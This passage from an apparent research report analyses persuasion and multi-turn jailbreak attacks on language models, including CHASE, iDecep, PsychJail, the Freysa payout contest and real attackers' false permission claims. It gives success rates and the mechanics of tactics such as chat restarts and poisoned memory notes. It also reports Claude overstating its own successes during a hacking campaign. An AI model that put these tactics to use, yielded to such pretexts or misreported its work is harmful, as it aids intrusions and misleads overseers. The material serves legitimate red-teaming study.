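The results for the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, as percentages, were:

| Target | Direct request | Disguised history (CHASE) | History from CFA | History from DRA | CHASE with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 98.3 | 61.3 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 20.8 | 13.1 |
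| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 95.2 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| ChatGLM-4 | 1.3 | 92.7 | 63.5 | 21.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8 | 85.8 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 94.6 | 62.5 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 81.0 | 30.4 | 17.9 | 3.8 |

An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4, a trained classifier and at least three of five human specialists all judged the reply harmful. CHASE got up to six tries per request, but retrying cannot explain the gap between it and direct requests. Six independent tries at the direct-request success rate of 1.3% would produce at least one success less than 8% of the time. All seven target models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

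A success also means less here than in most attacks, because the attacker already has a harmful answer from Qwen before contacting the target. Hao and colleagues checked whether the target only repeated that answer. On AdvBench, the targets' replies scored 0.12 to 0.29 points higher for harmfulness on a five-point scale than the inserted conversations. The similarity in meaning between the two never exceeded 0.642 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. The targets evidently produced new text, but it is less clear how much useful information that text added.

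Hao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to coherence. They argue that the target is misled into "thinking" it wrote the harmful replies, so a refusal would be inconsistent with them. Their own variations make this doubtful. When they replaced the disguised conversations with ones produced by two other attacks, success fell to between 30% and 64% with CFA and to about 20% with DRA. They describe the harm in those histories as obvious. If consistency drove compliance, openly harmful histories should work at least as well as disguised ones, so the disguise probably accounts for much of the original success. The comparison doesn't isolate the disguise, however, because DRA is a single-turn attack and its histories would also have differed in length and form.

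The effect of a warning is also evidence against a strong pull toward consistency. When every user message began with an instruction to refuse unsafe questions, including any that arrived through the conversation history, CHASE succeeded on at most 15.4% of requests against any target model. The warning may have made the models more cautious in general, but if so, they did not become much more cautious with harmless questions. On a test of 450 harmless and harmful prompts, GPT-4o's share of correct decisions to answer or refuse fell only from 98.2% to 97.1%.

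One result fits the idea that a model's own replies matter. Hao and colleagues combined the four messages of each script into one, so Qwen had no earlier replies to be consistent with. The attack's success rate was 72.1%, compared with 100% when Qwen answered the four messages one at a time. But the rate may also have dropped because a single reply had to cover all four questions, which left less room for detail.

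CHASE has no condition that attributes the same history to someone else. The closest substitute is a test by Bullwinkel and colleagues that moved the model's replies into a user's message. The replies generally still worked there, which suggests that the words matter more than who wrote them.

A more direct test may be possible. Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Panickssery and others that GPT-4 and Llama 2 can distinguish their own writing from text by people and by other models. They also cite Ackerman and Panickssery, who found a direction in a small Llama 3 model's representations that makes it claim or deny having written a text. An experimenter could insert a harmful conversation history and then use this direction to steer the model toward denying that it wrote the replies. If the attack worked just as well, the model's apparent commitment would not depend on regarding the words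 as its own.

### How people respond to a tactic they recognize

People learn over time how salespeople and advertisers operate, and they use that knowledge to protect themselves. Friestad and Wright described this in 1994 as the Persuasion Knowledge Model. Feng and colleagues build on its change-of-meaning principle, which holds that once a person recognizes a remark as a persuasion attempt, the remark means something different to them and loses its force. For example, a shopper may enjoy hearing that a coat suits her until she hears the shop assistant tell the next three customers the same thing. She then interprets the compliment as a sales tactic rather than an opinion about the coat.

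The formal version of Feng and colleagues gives the target a hidden state, z, that records which tactics it has already recognized:

z_t ~ P(· | z_{t−1}, q_t)

r_t ~ M(· | z_t, H_{t−1}, q_t)

As before, q_t is the message, r_t the reply and H_{t−1} the earlier conversation. The first line says that the new state depends on the old state and the new message. The second says that the reply depends on the state as well as the text. For each family of tactics c, such as flattery, the target starts out naive and moves to a guarded state g(c) when it recognizes one. With c_t for the tactic in use and s_t for the judge's score of the reply, from 0 to 1, the principle becomes

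E[s_t | z_t = g(c), c_t = c] < E[s_t | z_t = naive, c_t = c]

In words, the expected success of flattery is lower against a target that is on guard against it. The inequality doesn't cover other tactics, so an attacker whose flattery has failed should switch to something else. It is also a weaker claim than Meincke and Shapiro's. A tactic can become less effective and still work better than a plain request, whereas a target that rebels is less likely to comply than if the attacker had asked plainly.

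The attacker never sees z and has to estimate it from the replies. Feng and colleagues write the estimate as a probability for each possible state, given the harmful goal and the conversation so far. Their attacker must write down its estimate before it chooses a tactic. An attacker that outputs only messages can still use everything the estimate depends on, because all of it is in the transcript, so I think they go too far in arguing that such an attacker cannot represent the estimate. PsychJail's training checks only that the written estimate has the right format, so an attacker could earn its reward with a badly mistaken estimate.

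Feng and colleagues assume the hidden state rather than measuring it. Most of PsychJail's successes came on the first turn, before an earlier tactic could have made the target more resistant, so they provide little evidence for or against the inequality.

There is also a question of where the state could be. A person's wariness is in the person. A model without saved memory works out everything afresh from the text, so its state can only be a function of that text:

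z_t = f(H_{t−1}, q_t)

Substituting this into the line for r_t gives a reply that depends on the transcript and the new message, as every chat model's reply does. The Persuasion Knowledge Model therefore adds something only if f has the shape that the inequality describes. To test this, an experimenter could compare how often a tactic succeeds after it has already failed once with how often it succeeds after a different tactic has failed, keeping the number of refusals the same in both transcripts. If a refusal simply makes the next refusal more probable, both success rates would fall equally. Recognition of a particular tactic should lower the success rate more when that tactic is repeated.

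### A target that forgets each conversation

If a shop clerk forgot each customer who left, a customer could try flattery, get a firm no, step outside and come back in. The customer would now know that flattery had failed and could try a sob story on a clerk who remembered no earlier attempt. By the third visit, the customer might know the clerk's habits rather well.

A chat model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each new chat with no record of earlier ones. This may protect it from persuasion that relies on promises or friendships from those chats. But the model also loses any suspicion it had formed, so only the attacker can learn from earlier attempts.

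Some made-up numbers show how much this could be worth. Say that a naive target recognizes a tactic half of the time, and that it then stays guarded for the rest of the conversation. The tactic succeeds 20% of the time if the target is naive and 2% if it is guarded. The first message therefore succeeds 11% of the time (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02). An attacker who opens five new chats has a chance of at least one success of

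1 − (1 − 0.11)^5 ≈ 44%

If the attacker instead sends five messages in one conversation, the chance F_k that all k messages fail is

F_k = 0.5 × 0.98^k + 0.5 × 0.80 × F_{k−1}, with F_0 = 1

The first term covers a target that recognizes the tactic at once and stays guarded, and the second covers one that doesn't notice the tactic but refuses anyway. After five messages, F_5 is about 0.77, so the attacker succeeds about 23% of the time. Restarting nearly doubles the success rate, even though the messages are no better.

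Restarting helps only if the target recognizes the attack on some tries and misses it on others. If it recognizes the same wording every time, it becomes guarded again after each restart, and five tries succeed just under 10% of the time (1 − 0.98^5) with or without restarts. In that case, changing the message would help the attacker more than starting a new chat.

Restarting also discards whatever the attacker has built up, such as a plausible role or a series of small agreements, so it suits short attacks better than long ones. Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door jailbreak avoid this loss by deleting only the refused exchange, which formally returns the target from z_t to z_{t−1}. Human persuasion has no equivalent, because a salesperson cannot erase a customer's memory of the moment they became suspicious while keeping the rest of the conversation intact.

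### Memory that lasts between conversations

Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to the text of later conversations, so starting a new chat does not guarantee a model with no record of earlier attempts. If the notes show that the user spent yesterday trying to get instructions for a weapon, the model can be more cautious from the start of today's conversation, as a person who remembered would be.

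Memory can also preserve an attacker's false claims. If a user claims to be a nurse on Monday, the notes the model reads on Friday may state this as fact. People make this mistake too, when they remember a claim but forget who made it. Short notes make the mistake easier because "says she is a nurse" differs only slightly from "is a nurse", and the model no longer has the conversation that would have raised doubts. An attacker could also spread a staged request over several days, so that no conversation contains more than one or two steps.

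An attacker can keep an account whose saved notes make them look trustworthy and abandon one whose notes make them look suspicious. They can then start again as a stranger by opening another account or using the model through an interface without saved notes. Saved memory therefore makes restarting harder only if the company can connect the new account to the old one, or if the attacker stays on the same account.

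### Persona drift in long conversations

The four traits concern how a target responds to the attacker, but a model's character can also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift and measure it as movement along the Assistant Axis. They had three language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each pairing had 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical talk about AI.

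The models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. Nobody in these conversations was attempting a jailbreak. In separate case studies, drifting models encouraged a user's delusions or growing isolation.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was previously. Using only the content of that message, they could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the reply before. Drift therefore doesn't seem to work like fatigue or growing attachment, where each turn would wear the model down a little further.

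That conclusion needs some care because the user's messages become more emotional or philosophical as a conversation goes on, so the latest message also carries information about what led up to it. Lu and colleagues did not test whether adding the previous position would improve the same prediction. To separate the two influences, an experimenter could send the same message after a short, calm conversation and after a long, intense one.

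For an attacker, drift matters only if it makes harmful replies more likely. To test this, Lu and colleagues gave models various roles to play in 2,750 openings, and followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the usual persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. The particular role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. Distance from the usual persona seems to remove a restraint without determining how the model then behaves. The instruction to play the role would still have been in the transcript at the second question, so it could have influenced the reply directly.

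Changing the position on the axis provides stronger evidence of cause. Lu and colleagues prevented the model's representation h from falling below a set level τ along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. The formula raises it to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This intervention cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, with no loss on four tests of ability. Those jailbreaks assign the role in one instruction, so the figure does not measure slow drift. Lu and colleagues offer only a few case studies of long conversations, in which the same intervention prevented the harmful replies. All three models are much less capable than current frontier models, and they answered without reasoning first.

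One case study shows that drift has little in common with fatigue. The first message told Qwen to play a dealer in illegal financial information, and Qwen left its usual persona and answered harmful questions. The user then asked several ordinary questions that called for explanations and practical advice. Qwen moved back into its usual range on the axis, and when the user asked another harmful question, it refused in half of the runs. A person worn down by a long conversation might instead have become easier to persuade.

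## What attackers know about a model's training and deployment

To tailor tactics to a model, an attacker has to know something about how the developer trained it, how a company deployed it, or how it reacted to earlier messages.

| Knowledge of | Where an attacker gets it | How reliable it is | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Published policies, research papers, test results | Good on what the developer wants, weaker on what the model does | The reason the attacker gives for a request |
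| Deployment | Published or leaked instructions, the product itself, the attacker's own settings | Complete if the attacker chose the settings, otherwise patchy | The role the attacker claims, and which tools to aim at |
| Behavior | Test messages to the model | Direct, but noisy and soon out of date | Which tactic to try first, and when to drop it |

### Policies, training methods and side effects

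Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's Model Spec are the most convenient sources on training, because they are public and describe the behavior each company wants. An attacker can look up which requests the model should answer differently depending on who is asking and why, then pretend to be a user who qualifies. If the policy forbids something under all circumstances, a false identity won't help, and the attacker has to disguise the request as a different one.

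These documents are a better guide to the company's intentions than to the model's behavior. Training can fall short of the policy, and a company can revise the policy after training the model. An attacker who plans around a written exception may find that the model refuses anyway.

Some attackers try to get unpublished documents out of the model itself. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude 4.5 Opus to output a text of 14,000 tokens, or word fragments, that the model called its "Soul overview". Weiss was used to Claude models inventing parts of their system prompts, so he had reason to doubt that the text was real. Length and fluency don't show that a text is real, since a language model can write fluently about rules that don't exist. Getting the same passages in many separate conversations is better evidence, though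 a model can also repeat something it invented.

Companies also write about the side effects of training. The best known is sycophancy. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* defines it as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would help them, and says that sycophantic models tend to abandon correct positions under pressure. An attacker who expects this might keep insisting instead of inventing a credential. But a model that abandons a correct date when a user objects will not necessarily abandon a refusal, because safety training works on refusals directly.

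Anthropic also had newer models take over conversations that older Claude models had begun and sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. An attacker who relies on long conversations could take those figures as a reason to target Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three. But the test was about users' well-being, and a model that recovers poorly in those conversations might still refuse to help with a weapon.

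Outside test results can be more useful to an attacker than a policy, because they show what models did. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for sycophancy and support for misuse, among other things. They ran simulations with some of the safeguards around the models switched off, so an attacker would face more resistance from the finished product. The OpenAI models tested included o3 and o4-mini, which are now several generations old.

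### iDecep, an attack designed around a training method

*Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, a 2026 conference paper from Carnegie Mellon University by Wang, Sycara and Xie, looks for a weakness in a published training method called safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Earlier safety training taught models to answer or refuse based on the request. Safe completion evaluates the reply instead, penalizing replies that break the policy and rewarding replies that are as helpful as the policy allows. The model may therefore answer part of an ambiguous request, or decline and offer something safer.

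Wang and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way could misjudge how harmful its own alternatives are. Their attack, iDecep (for "intention deception"), uses a language model to give each harmful goal a harmless-sounding purpose and maintain that purpose throughout the conversation. Unlike Crescendo, iDecep stays close to the goal from the start, using the stated purpose to make its requests look legitimate. It then follows up on promising parts of the target's replies.

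The paper divides each reply into a direct answer and any alternative that the model offers in its place. The success rate is then the sum of two parts:

P(attack) = P(direct) + P(alternative only)

Wang and colleagues call success of the "alternative only" kind para-jailbreaking. With Qwen-Plus as the attacker and 100 goals from AdvBench, the results in percent were:

| Target | Crescendo, total | iDecep, total | iDecep, direct | iDecep, alternative only |
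|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 59 | 25 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 63 | 12 | 51 |

iDecep worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which is older than safe completion. If the attack worked because of safe completion, it should have worked best on GPT-5. In direct answers alone, GPT-5 was the most resistant of the four models.

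The alternatives fit the theory better, since they make up 51 of the 63 successes on GPT-5. The zero for GPT-4o partly reflects the counting rule, which ignores alternatives once the model has given a harmful direct answer and so left only four goals where one could count. But Crescendo failed to get a direct answer from GPT-4o on 57 goals and got no harmful alternatives on those either, so GPT-4o probably did offer fewer. More than half of iDecep's successes on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also alternatives, though Wang and colleagues do not say that Anthropic uses safe completion. Any model that softens its refusals by offering other help might be open to the same attack.

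The alternatives may not be dangerous. In the paper's published example, GPT-5 declined to give procedural steps but offered an annotated list of laboratory equipment. A judge who didn't count such lists as successes would put the success rate on GPT-5 closer to 12% than to 63%.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the deception matters more than the attacker's ability, because the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded with it too. Against GPT-5, GPT-3.5 Turbo achieved 79% of the AdvBench goals, more than Qwen-Plus did, but on a second set of 100 goals about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks it achieved 52% to Qwen-Plus's 63%. Ability still mattered against Claude Sonnet 4.5, where using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Qwen-Plus lowered the success rate from 59% to 36% on AdvBench and from 53% to 31% on the second set.

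The paper includes a theorem that intention deception raises the risk of para-jailbreaking. The theorem assumes that, at some turn, the deception makes dangerous alternatives at least as likely as they would be without it. This assumption is most of the theorem's conclusion, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

The experiments don't show how much knowing about safe completion helped the attack. iDecep can regenerate replies and open several branches of a conversation, and Wang and colleagues do not say that the rival attacks had an equal query budget. iDecep also chooses its cover story based only on the harmful goal, and it ran the same procedure on all four target models. Knowledge of GPT-5's training therefore influenced the attack's design but had little effect on the tactics chosen for a given target. To find out whether that knowledge helped, researchers would need to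 run iDecep and a general attack on two versions of one model, one trained with safe completion and one without.

### The system prompt, tools and filters

An attacker may know about a deployment's instructions from the company, the tools the model can use, the filters around it and any notes it keeps. Some of this can be learned by using the product. For instance, a chatbot that can look up orders has a tool for doing so, and an attacker might try making a false claim about an order. The product may also accept images. When Wang and colleagues paired each AdvBench goal with a harmless picture from the internet, iDecep's success rate on GPT-5 rose from 63% to 84%.

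The system prompt is usually hidden, and an attacker who asks the model for it may get a made-up one. Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, says that incentives in system prompts, tools and interfaces make models susceptible in ways that testers can measure. That seems plausible, since a shop's chatbot told to keep customers happy may respond to a complaint differently from one told to prevent fraud, even if both run on the same model.

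An attacker may be able to argue a model out of a refusal, but a better argument won't necessarily get a message past a separate filter, which takes no part in the conversation. Mindgard's *Discover what your AI can do before an attacker does* mentions research on detecting hidden filters from outside and distinguishing their blocks from the model's refusals. An attacker who could do that would know when to stop arguing and change the wording.

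In a November 2024 contest, attackers knew nearly everything about the deployment. Players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a prize fund and had a tool for paying it out. Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that the system prompt and source code were public. The Decoder describes the public part as the front-end code and the smart contract, the blockchain program that held the money.

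A player got the Freysa agent to pay out after 482 messages from 195 participants. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the winner convinced the agent that its payout function was for receiving money, then offered a $100 donation. The agent called the function to accept the donation and sent the winner $47,316. Unlike general flattery or a false credential, this tactic required knowledge of the deployment, because the winner had to know that the function existed and how the agent understood its purpose.

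However, 481 messages failed even though their writers could read the same instructions, so the success rate per message was about 0.2%. The players also had good reason to think before they wrote, because the price of a message started at $10 and rose by 0.78% each time, reaching about $420 for the last one. (The Decoder gives nearly that figure, $418.93, as the average cost, but at those rates the average would be about $110.) Everyone in the contest could read the system prompt, so nobody can say how a group without it would have done.

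Willison calls the contest a prompt injection challenge, the usual name for attacks that get a model to act against its deployer's instructions. Strictly speaking, the winner did not jailbreak the model, because the rule against paying out came from this game's instructions, not from safety training. A model's resistance to one kind of attack may be a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

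### Learning a model's habits by probing

An attacker who knows nothing about a model's training or deployment can still send it messages and see how it responds. According to the Croatian news site Dnevnik.hr, which relays an interview from The Verge, Mindgard's chief executive says his researchers study models much as police interrogators study suspects, to find out which ones give in more easily to flattery, pressure or persistence. The researchers say they "gaslit" Claude into producing prohibited material, including instructions for explosives and malicious code.

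One successful conversation cannot show that a model has a stable character for a skilled questioner to uncover, as the comparison with interrogation implies it does. The same flattery might have failed the next day, or a plain request might have worked as well. To support the claim, Mindgard would have to predict in advance which tactic will work on a model, and do so more accurately than someone guessing. The company also has a financial interest in the claim, because it sells the service that such profiling would make necessary.

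Probing measures the actual product, including any hidden instructions, but it takes many messages. Suppose one tactic succeeds 10% of the time on a model and another 20%. If an attacker tries each tactic twenty times, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants one success, but learning the model's habits takes hundreds of messages, and the company may notice them or replace the model in the meantime.

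Training an attacker program against one target model probes that model more thoroughly, but what the program learns may not work on other models.

### What real attackers told the models

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work, although it sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had.

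The operators tried to persuade Claude by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling it that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, which kept Claude from seeing their combined purpose. They kept the overall plan in a separate program.

Anthropic does not say that the group had studied Claude's training or its published policy. The group wouldn't have needed to, because security professionals use such tools every day and claiming to be one is an obvious thing to try. Anthropic also doesn't say how many requests Claude refused or which other stories the operators tried first, so the pretext's success rate is unknown. The pretext eventually stopped working, when the sustained activity exposed the operation.

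*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on logs that Cisco's threat intelligence team, Talos, collected from computers where hackers had been running AI programming tools. Talos found no elaborate tricks or encodings. Most of the time the attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. They often claimed to own the equipment, or said the work was part of a bug bounty program, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. They also often called it a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking game on systems built for the purpose.

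In one case, a model told the operator of a bulk email service that his messages would be deceptive because the recipients had never signed up. He replied that they were former users of his site. The model reversed its assessment based on that claim alone, then offered an unprompted explanation for why the names of the address lists suggested otherwise. It helped to persuade itself, which is what Persu-Agent deliberately tries to make models do.

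Other models were harder to convince. When apparent novices asked for help with attacking a company's systems, the models frequently required proof of authorization, though sometimes the attacker only had to repeat that this was bug bounty work. A model refused to run an exploit on a production website for one operator without written permission, but in other conversations that operator's short claim to own the site was enough. Talos also describes a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model persistently resisted him, but only after it had written the basic version.

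Some attackers already knew the deployment because they had set it up. One wrote in the model's saved notes that all targets were approved in advance, so every new session began with that false claim. The makers of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus split operations among more than a dozen agents with narrow tasks and phrased the instructions neutrally. This suggests they knew something about what makes models refuse, whether from trial and error or from reading, and it is the closest thing to tailoring in the logs.

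Talos gives no success rates, and its sample leaves out anyone careful enough to delete their logs. Those people might also be the ones who study a model before attacking it. The logs show that many attackers manage without knowing much about the model, but not how rare better-informed attackers are.

Nearly all of this was hacking. Testing a system for weaknesses is legal with the owner's permission and a crime without it, and the request can read the same in both cases. The right answer therefore depends on whether the user has permission, which an attacker can falsely claim. No owner's permission would make it acceptable to help with a biological weapon, so a plain claim should achieve much less there. The Talos logs are therefore good evidence only about requests that depend on authorization.

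In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Biasini of Talos advises companies not to trust the models' guardrails. This is sensible advice for defenders, particularly since one attacker in the logs argued at length with a model that kept refusing, then switched to a model without safety training and got what he wanted. That option also limits the value of tailoring an attack to a particular model. An attacker is unlikely to spend a week studying a model's constitution if a less restricted model can do the job the same day, but the study may be worthwhile if only the most capable models can do the job.

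### How to measure the value of prior knowledge

None of these cases compares attackers who knew about the model with attackers who didn't. An experiment could do so by giving both groups the same targets, goals, judge and query budget B. The value of the knowledge is then

V(B) = S_informed(B) − S_uninformed(B)

where S is the attack success rate. V depends on the budget, because an attacker with enough tries can find out by probing what another has read in a document. Suppose there are four possible cover stories for a request. One succeeds 30% of the time on this model, and the other three succeed 2% of the time. The informed attacker always uses the good one, the uninformed attacker picks at random, and all tries are independent. The success rates in percent are:

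| Tries | Informed | Uninformed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.2 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 84.8 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.9 |

In this example, knowledge helps the attacker a lot if the company blocks them after five tries, but hardly at all if it blocks them after fifty. A study that tested only one budget could reach either conclusion, depending on the budget. The attacker's probing messages also have to count toward the budget.

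The uninformed group should receive a behavior policy of similar length for a different model, because a policy's general ideas about what makes requests acceptable might help against any model. Comparing this group with one that receives the target's own policy measures the value of knowing this target. Separate groups could receive the system prompt or a summary of earlier test conversations, which would show which of the three kinds of knowledge matters most.

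It is difficult to keep an attacker uninformed when it is a language model, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are public and a recent model may well have seen them in training. The cleanest solution would be to train an open model on a new, unpublished policy with some unusual exceptions, then show the policy to only half of the attackers.

The experiment would also need about 350 goals per group to detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% by the usual statistical standards. Wang and colleagues used 100 per benchmark, which is enough to detect differences as large as iDecep's lead over Crescendo but too few to detect a modest benefit from reading a document.

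### Whether developers should publish their behavior policies

The main reason for a company to publish its rules is that outsiders can then hold it to them. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether a strange reply was a mistake or what the company wanted. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, needed OpenAI's usage policy to check whether test requests were really prohibited. The LessWrong post about Claude's constitution could criticize how Claude should treat a user who claims to be a nurse because Anthropic had published its reasoning. Such criticism can also improve safety, since it may expose a bad exception before an attacker uses it.

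However, a policy that explains when a model should help also shows attackers what to lie about. Its reasons reveal more than a list of banned subjects would, because an attacker can see which considerations are supposed to change the answer. iDecep shows that researchers start from published accounts of training when they design attacks, and criminals can read the same papers.

Defenders of publication can reply that the useful lies are mostly easy to guess. The attackers in the Talos logs got far by saying that they had permission, a lie they could think of without reading a policy document. Secrecy is also hard to keep if users can extract parts of a document from the model. The requirement in the LessWrong post that rules work even when users know them is similar to a long-standing one in encryption, where engineers want a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about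 it except the key.

The analogy with encryption is limited because a model that relies on the user's story to decide often has nothing equivalent to a key. An encrypted message stays safe because its key is secret and practically impossible to guess, but an attacker can tell the model the same story as an honest user. Publishing the model's rule therefore removes some protection, even if that protection was never very good. Checking claims of permission outside the conversation would work more like a key.

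How much a published rule helps an attacker probably depends on the kind of rule. Publishing one of OpenAI's hard rules helps attackers little, since no story is supposed to get the model to produce the forbidden output. Publishing defaults and exceptions helps them more, but these also determine whether a real nurse or security tester gets an answer, so those users gain the most from seeing them. A company could publish all of these rules and still keep its filter thresholds and abuse-detection methods secret, because outsiders don't need those details to judge whether the rules are fair.

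The evidence so far gives developers little reason to keep their behavior policies secret. Attackers have succeeded with generic pretexts, and the attack built on a published training method worked best on models other than the one it was designed for. If attackers with a small budget clearly did better after reading an unpublished policy than those who had not read it, the case for withholding some of the policy's exceptions would be much stronger.

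## How susceptibility differs from model to model

Choosing tactics for a particular model helps an attacker only if models differ in which tactics work on them, and the attacker can use only some of those differences. If the same tactics worked on every model, the attacker could find the best one once and reuse it.

### What a susceptibility profile measures

A model's susceptibility profile gives, for each tactic, the chance that it succeeds when an attacker uses it:

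s(M, c) = P(success | the attacker uses tactic c on model M)

A tactic's share of successful attacks differs from its success rate, because the share also depends on how often attackers tried the tactic. For example, attackers might flatter a model 800 times and succeed 80 times, then cite evidence 50 times and succeed 20 times. Flattery would account for 80% of the successes, but citing evidence would have four times the success rate (40% against 10%).

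Two models can have different profiles and still call for the same attack. The chance of success can be split into three parts:

logit s(M, c) = a_M + b_c + i_{M,c}

Here a_M is how susceptible the model is to persuasion by any tactic, b_c is how well the tactic works on models in general, and i_{M,c} is any extra effect of this tactic on this model. If storytelling succeeds 60% of the time on one model and 30% on another, while flattery succeeds 40% and 15%, storytelling is the better tactic against both. Tailoring the tactic to the model helps when i_{M,c} is large enough to change which tactic is best.

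Much of the variation between models seems to be in a_M, since in Cisco's test of closed models, an attack's success depended far more on the model than on the tactic.

### Seven principles on six open models

A tester can compare tactics fairly by using every tactic on every goal. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* did this by rewriting each of the 520 AdvBench requests with each of Cialdini's seven principles and sending every version to six open models. A judge scored how much harmful information each reply contained, and the average scores ranked the principles for each model.

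Scarcity ranked first on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Authority ranked last on Llama 3, and reciprocity ranked last on the other five models.

The ranking of persuasion principles was almost the same for Vicuna and Llama 2, with only liking and commitment swapped. However, persuasive requests succeeded on 71.7% of the goals with Vicuna and 27.7% with Llama 2. Vicuna's developers built it from a Llama model, so the two may have inherited the same pattern of susceptibility and differ mainly in how susceptible they are overall.

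The rankings have no margins of error, and some may rest on tiny differences. Llama 2's replies to persuasive requests averaged only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. One language model also wrote all the requests, each as a single message. If that model is bad at writing appeals to reciprocity, reciprocity will look weak on every target model.

### PsychJail's trained attackers

Feng and colleagues let the attacker choose its own tactics. They started PsychJail from a three-billion-parameter model and first trained it to imitate 5,686 conversations in which a much larger model attacked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They kept both failed and successful conversations so that this stage would teach the 40 tactics of Zeng and colleagues without favoring any. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each of the four targets.

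The reward for a successful conversation was

ρ = max over t of (s_t / t)

where s_t is the judge's score for the reply at turn t, from 0 to 1. A complete success therefore earned 1 on the first turn, 0.5 on the second and 0.2 on the fifth. Feng and colleagues expected the attackers to need several turns anyway, because a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request that comes without preparation.

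In the test, however, the first message alone achieved between 63% and 71% of the goals, depending on the target model. By this report's definition, most of PsychJail's successes were therefore persuasion attacks but not multi-turn ones.

The second message still helped considerably on some models. On Mistral 7B, success rose from 63.2% of goals after one turn to 91.0% after two, so the second message achieved about three quarters of the goals that the first had not. That rate is higher than the first message's, even though the first had already achieved the easiest goals. Retrying alone would not normally raise the rate, so the earlier exchange or the attacker's reaction to it probably helped. On Llama 3.1 8B, the second message achieved only a third of the remaining goals.

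PsychJail succeeded on 87.3% of goals on average, against 86.2% for the next-best method, *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025). *TROJail* trained the same small model against the same four targets, but without a list of persuasion tactics. It rewarded the model for getting a harmful final reply, avoiding refusals along the way, and steering the replies steadily closer to the subject of the goal.

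The gap of about one point depends on how the results are averaged. Feng and colleagues weighted three benchmarks equally, although one has 288 goals and another has 55. If every goal counts once, PsychJail achieved 1,896 of 2,172 goals and TROJail about 1,886, a lead of about ten. On Llama 3.1 8B, TROJail was slightly ahead.

PsychJail may have had fewer attempts per goal than TROJail, which would make its result more impressive. Feng and colleagues' figures for TROJail match those that Xiong and colleagues published, which count a goal as achieved if any of three attempts works. PsychJail's logs contain 9,663 attacker messages for the 2,172 goals, about as many as one five-turn conversation per goal would produce. But the classifier that judged PsychJail's success also supplied its training reward, so the attackers may have learned to exploit some of its mistakes.

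Feng and colleagues attribute their attack's success rate to its psychological design. When they stopped requiring the attacker to write an analysis of the target's state at every turn, success on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93.0% to 87.7%. But TROJail reached 92.3% on the same model without this analysis or named tactics. The analysis may therefore help an attacker built around it without being necessary for a strong attack.

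### Four profiles and a measure of breadth

For each target model, Feng and colleagues calculated how often each tactic worked, counting only the messages up to and including the first success in a conversation. Two other language models checked the attacker's tactic labels on a sample of 2,000 messages and agreed with 85.7% of them.

| Target | Most successful tactics (success rate, %) | Breadth (bits) | Proposed label |
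|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logical appeal (53), storytelling (38) | 1.56 | Rationalist |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Storytelling (63), logical appeal (47), evidence (34) | 1.47 | Credibility-driven |
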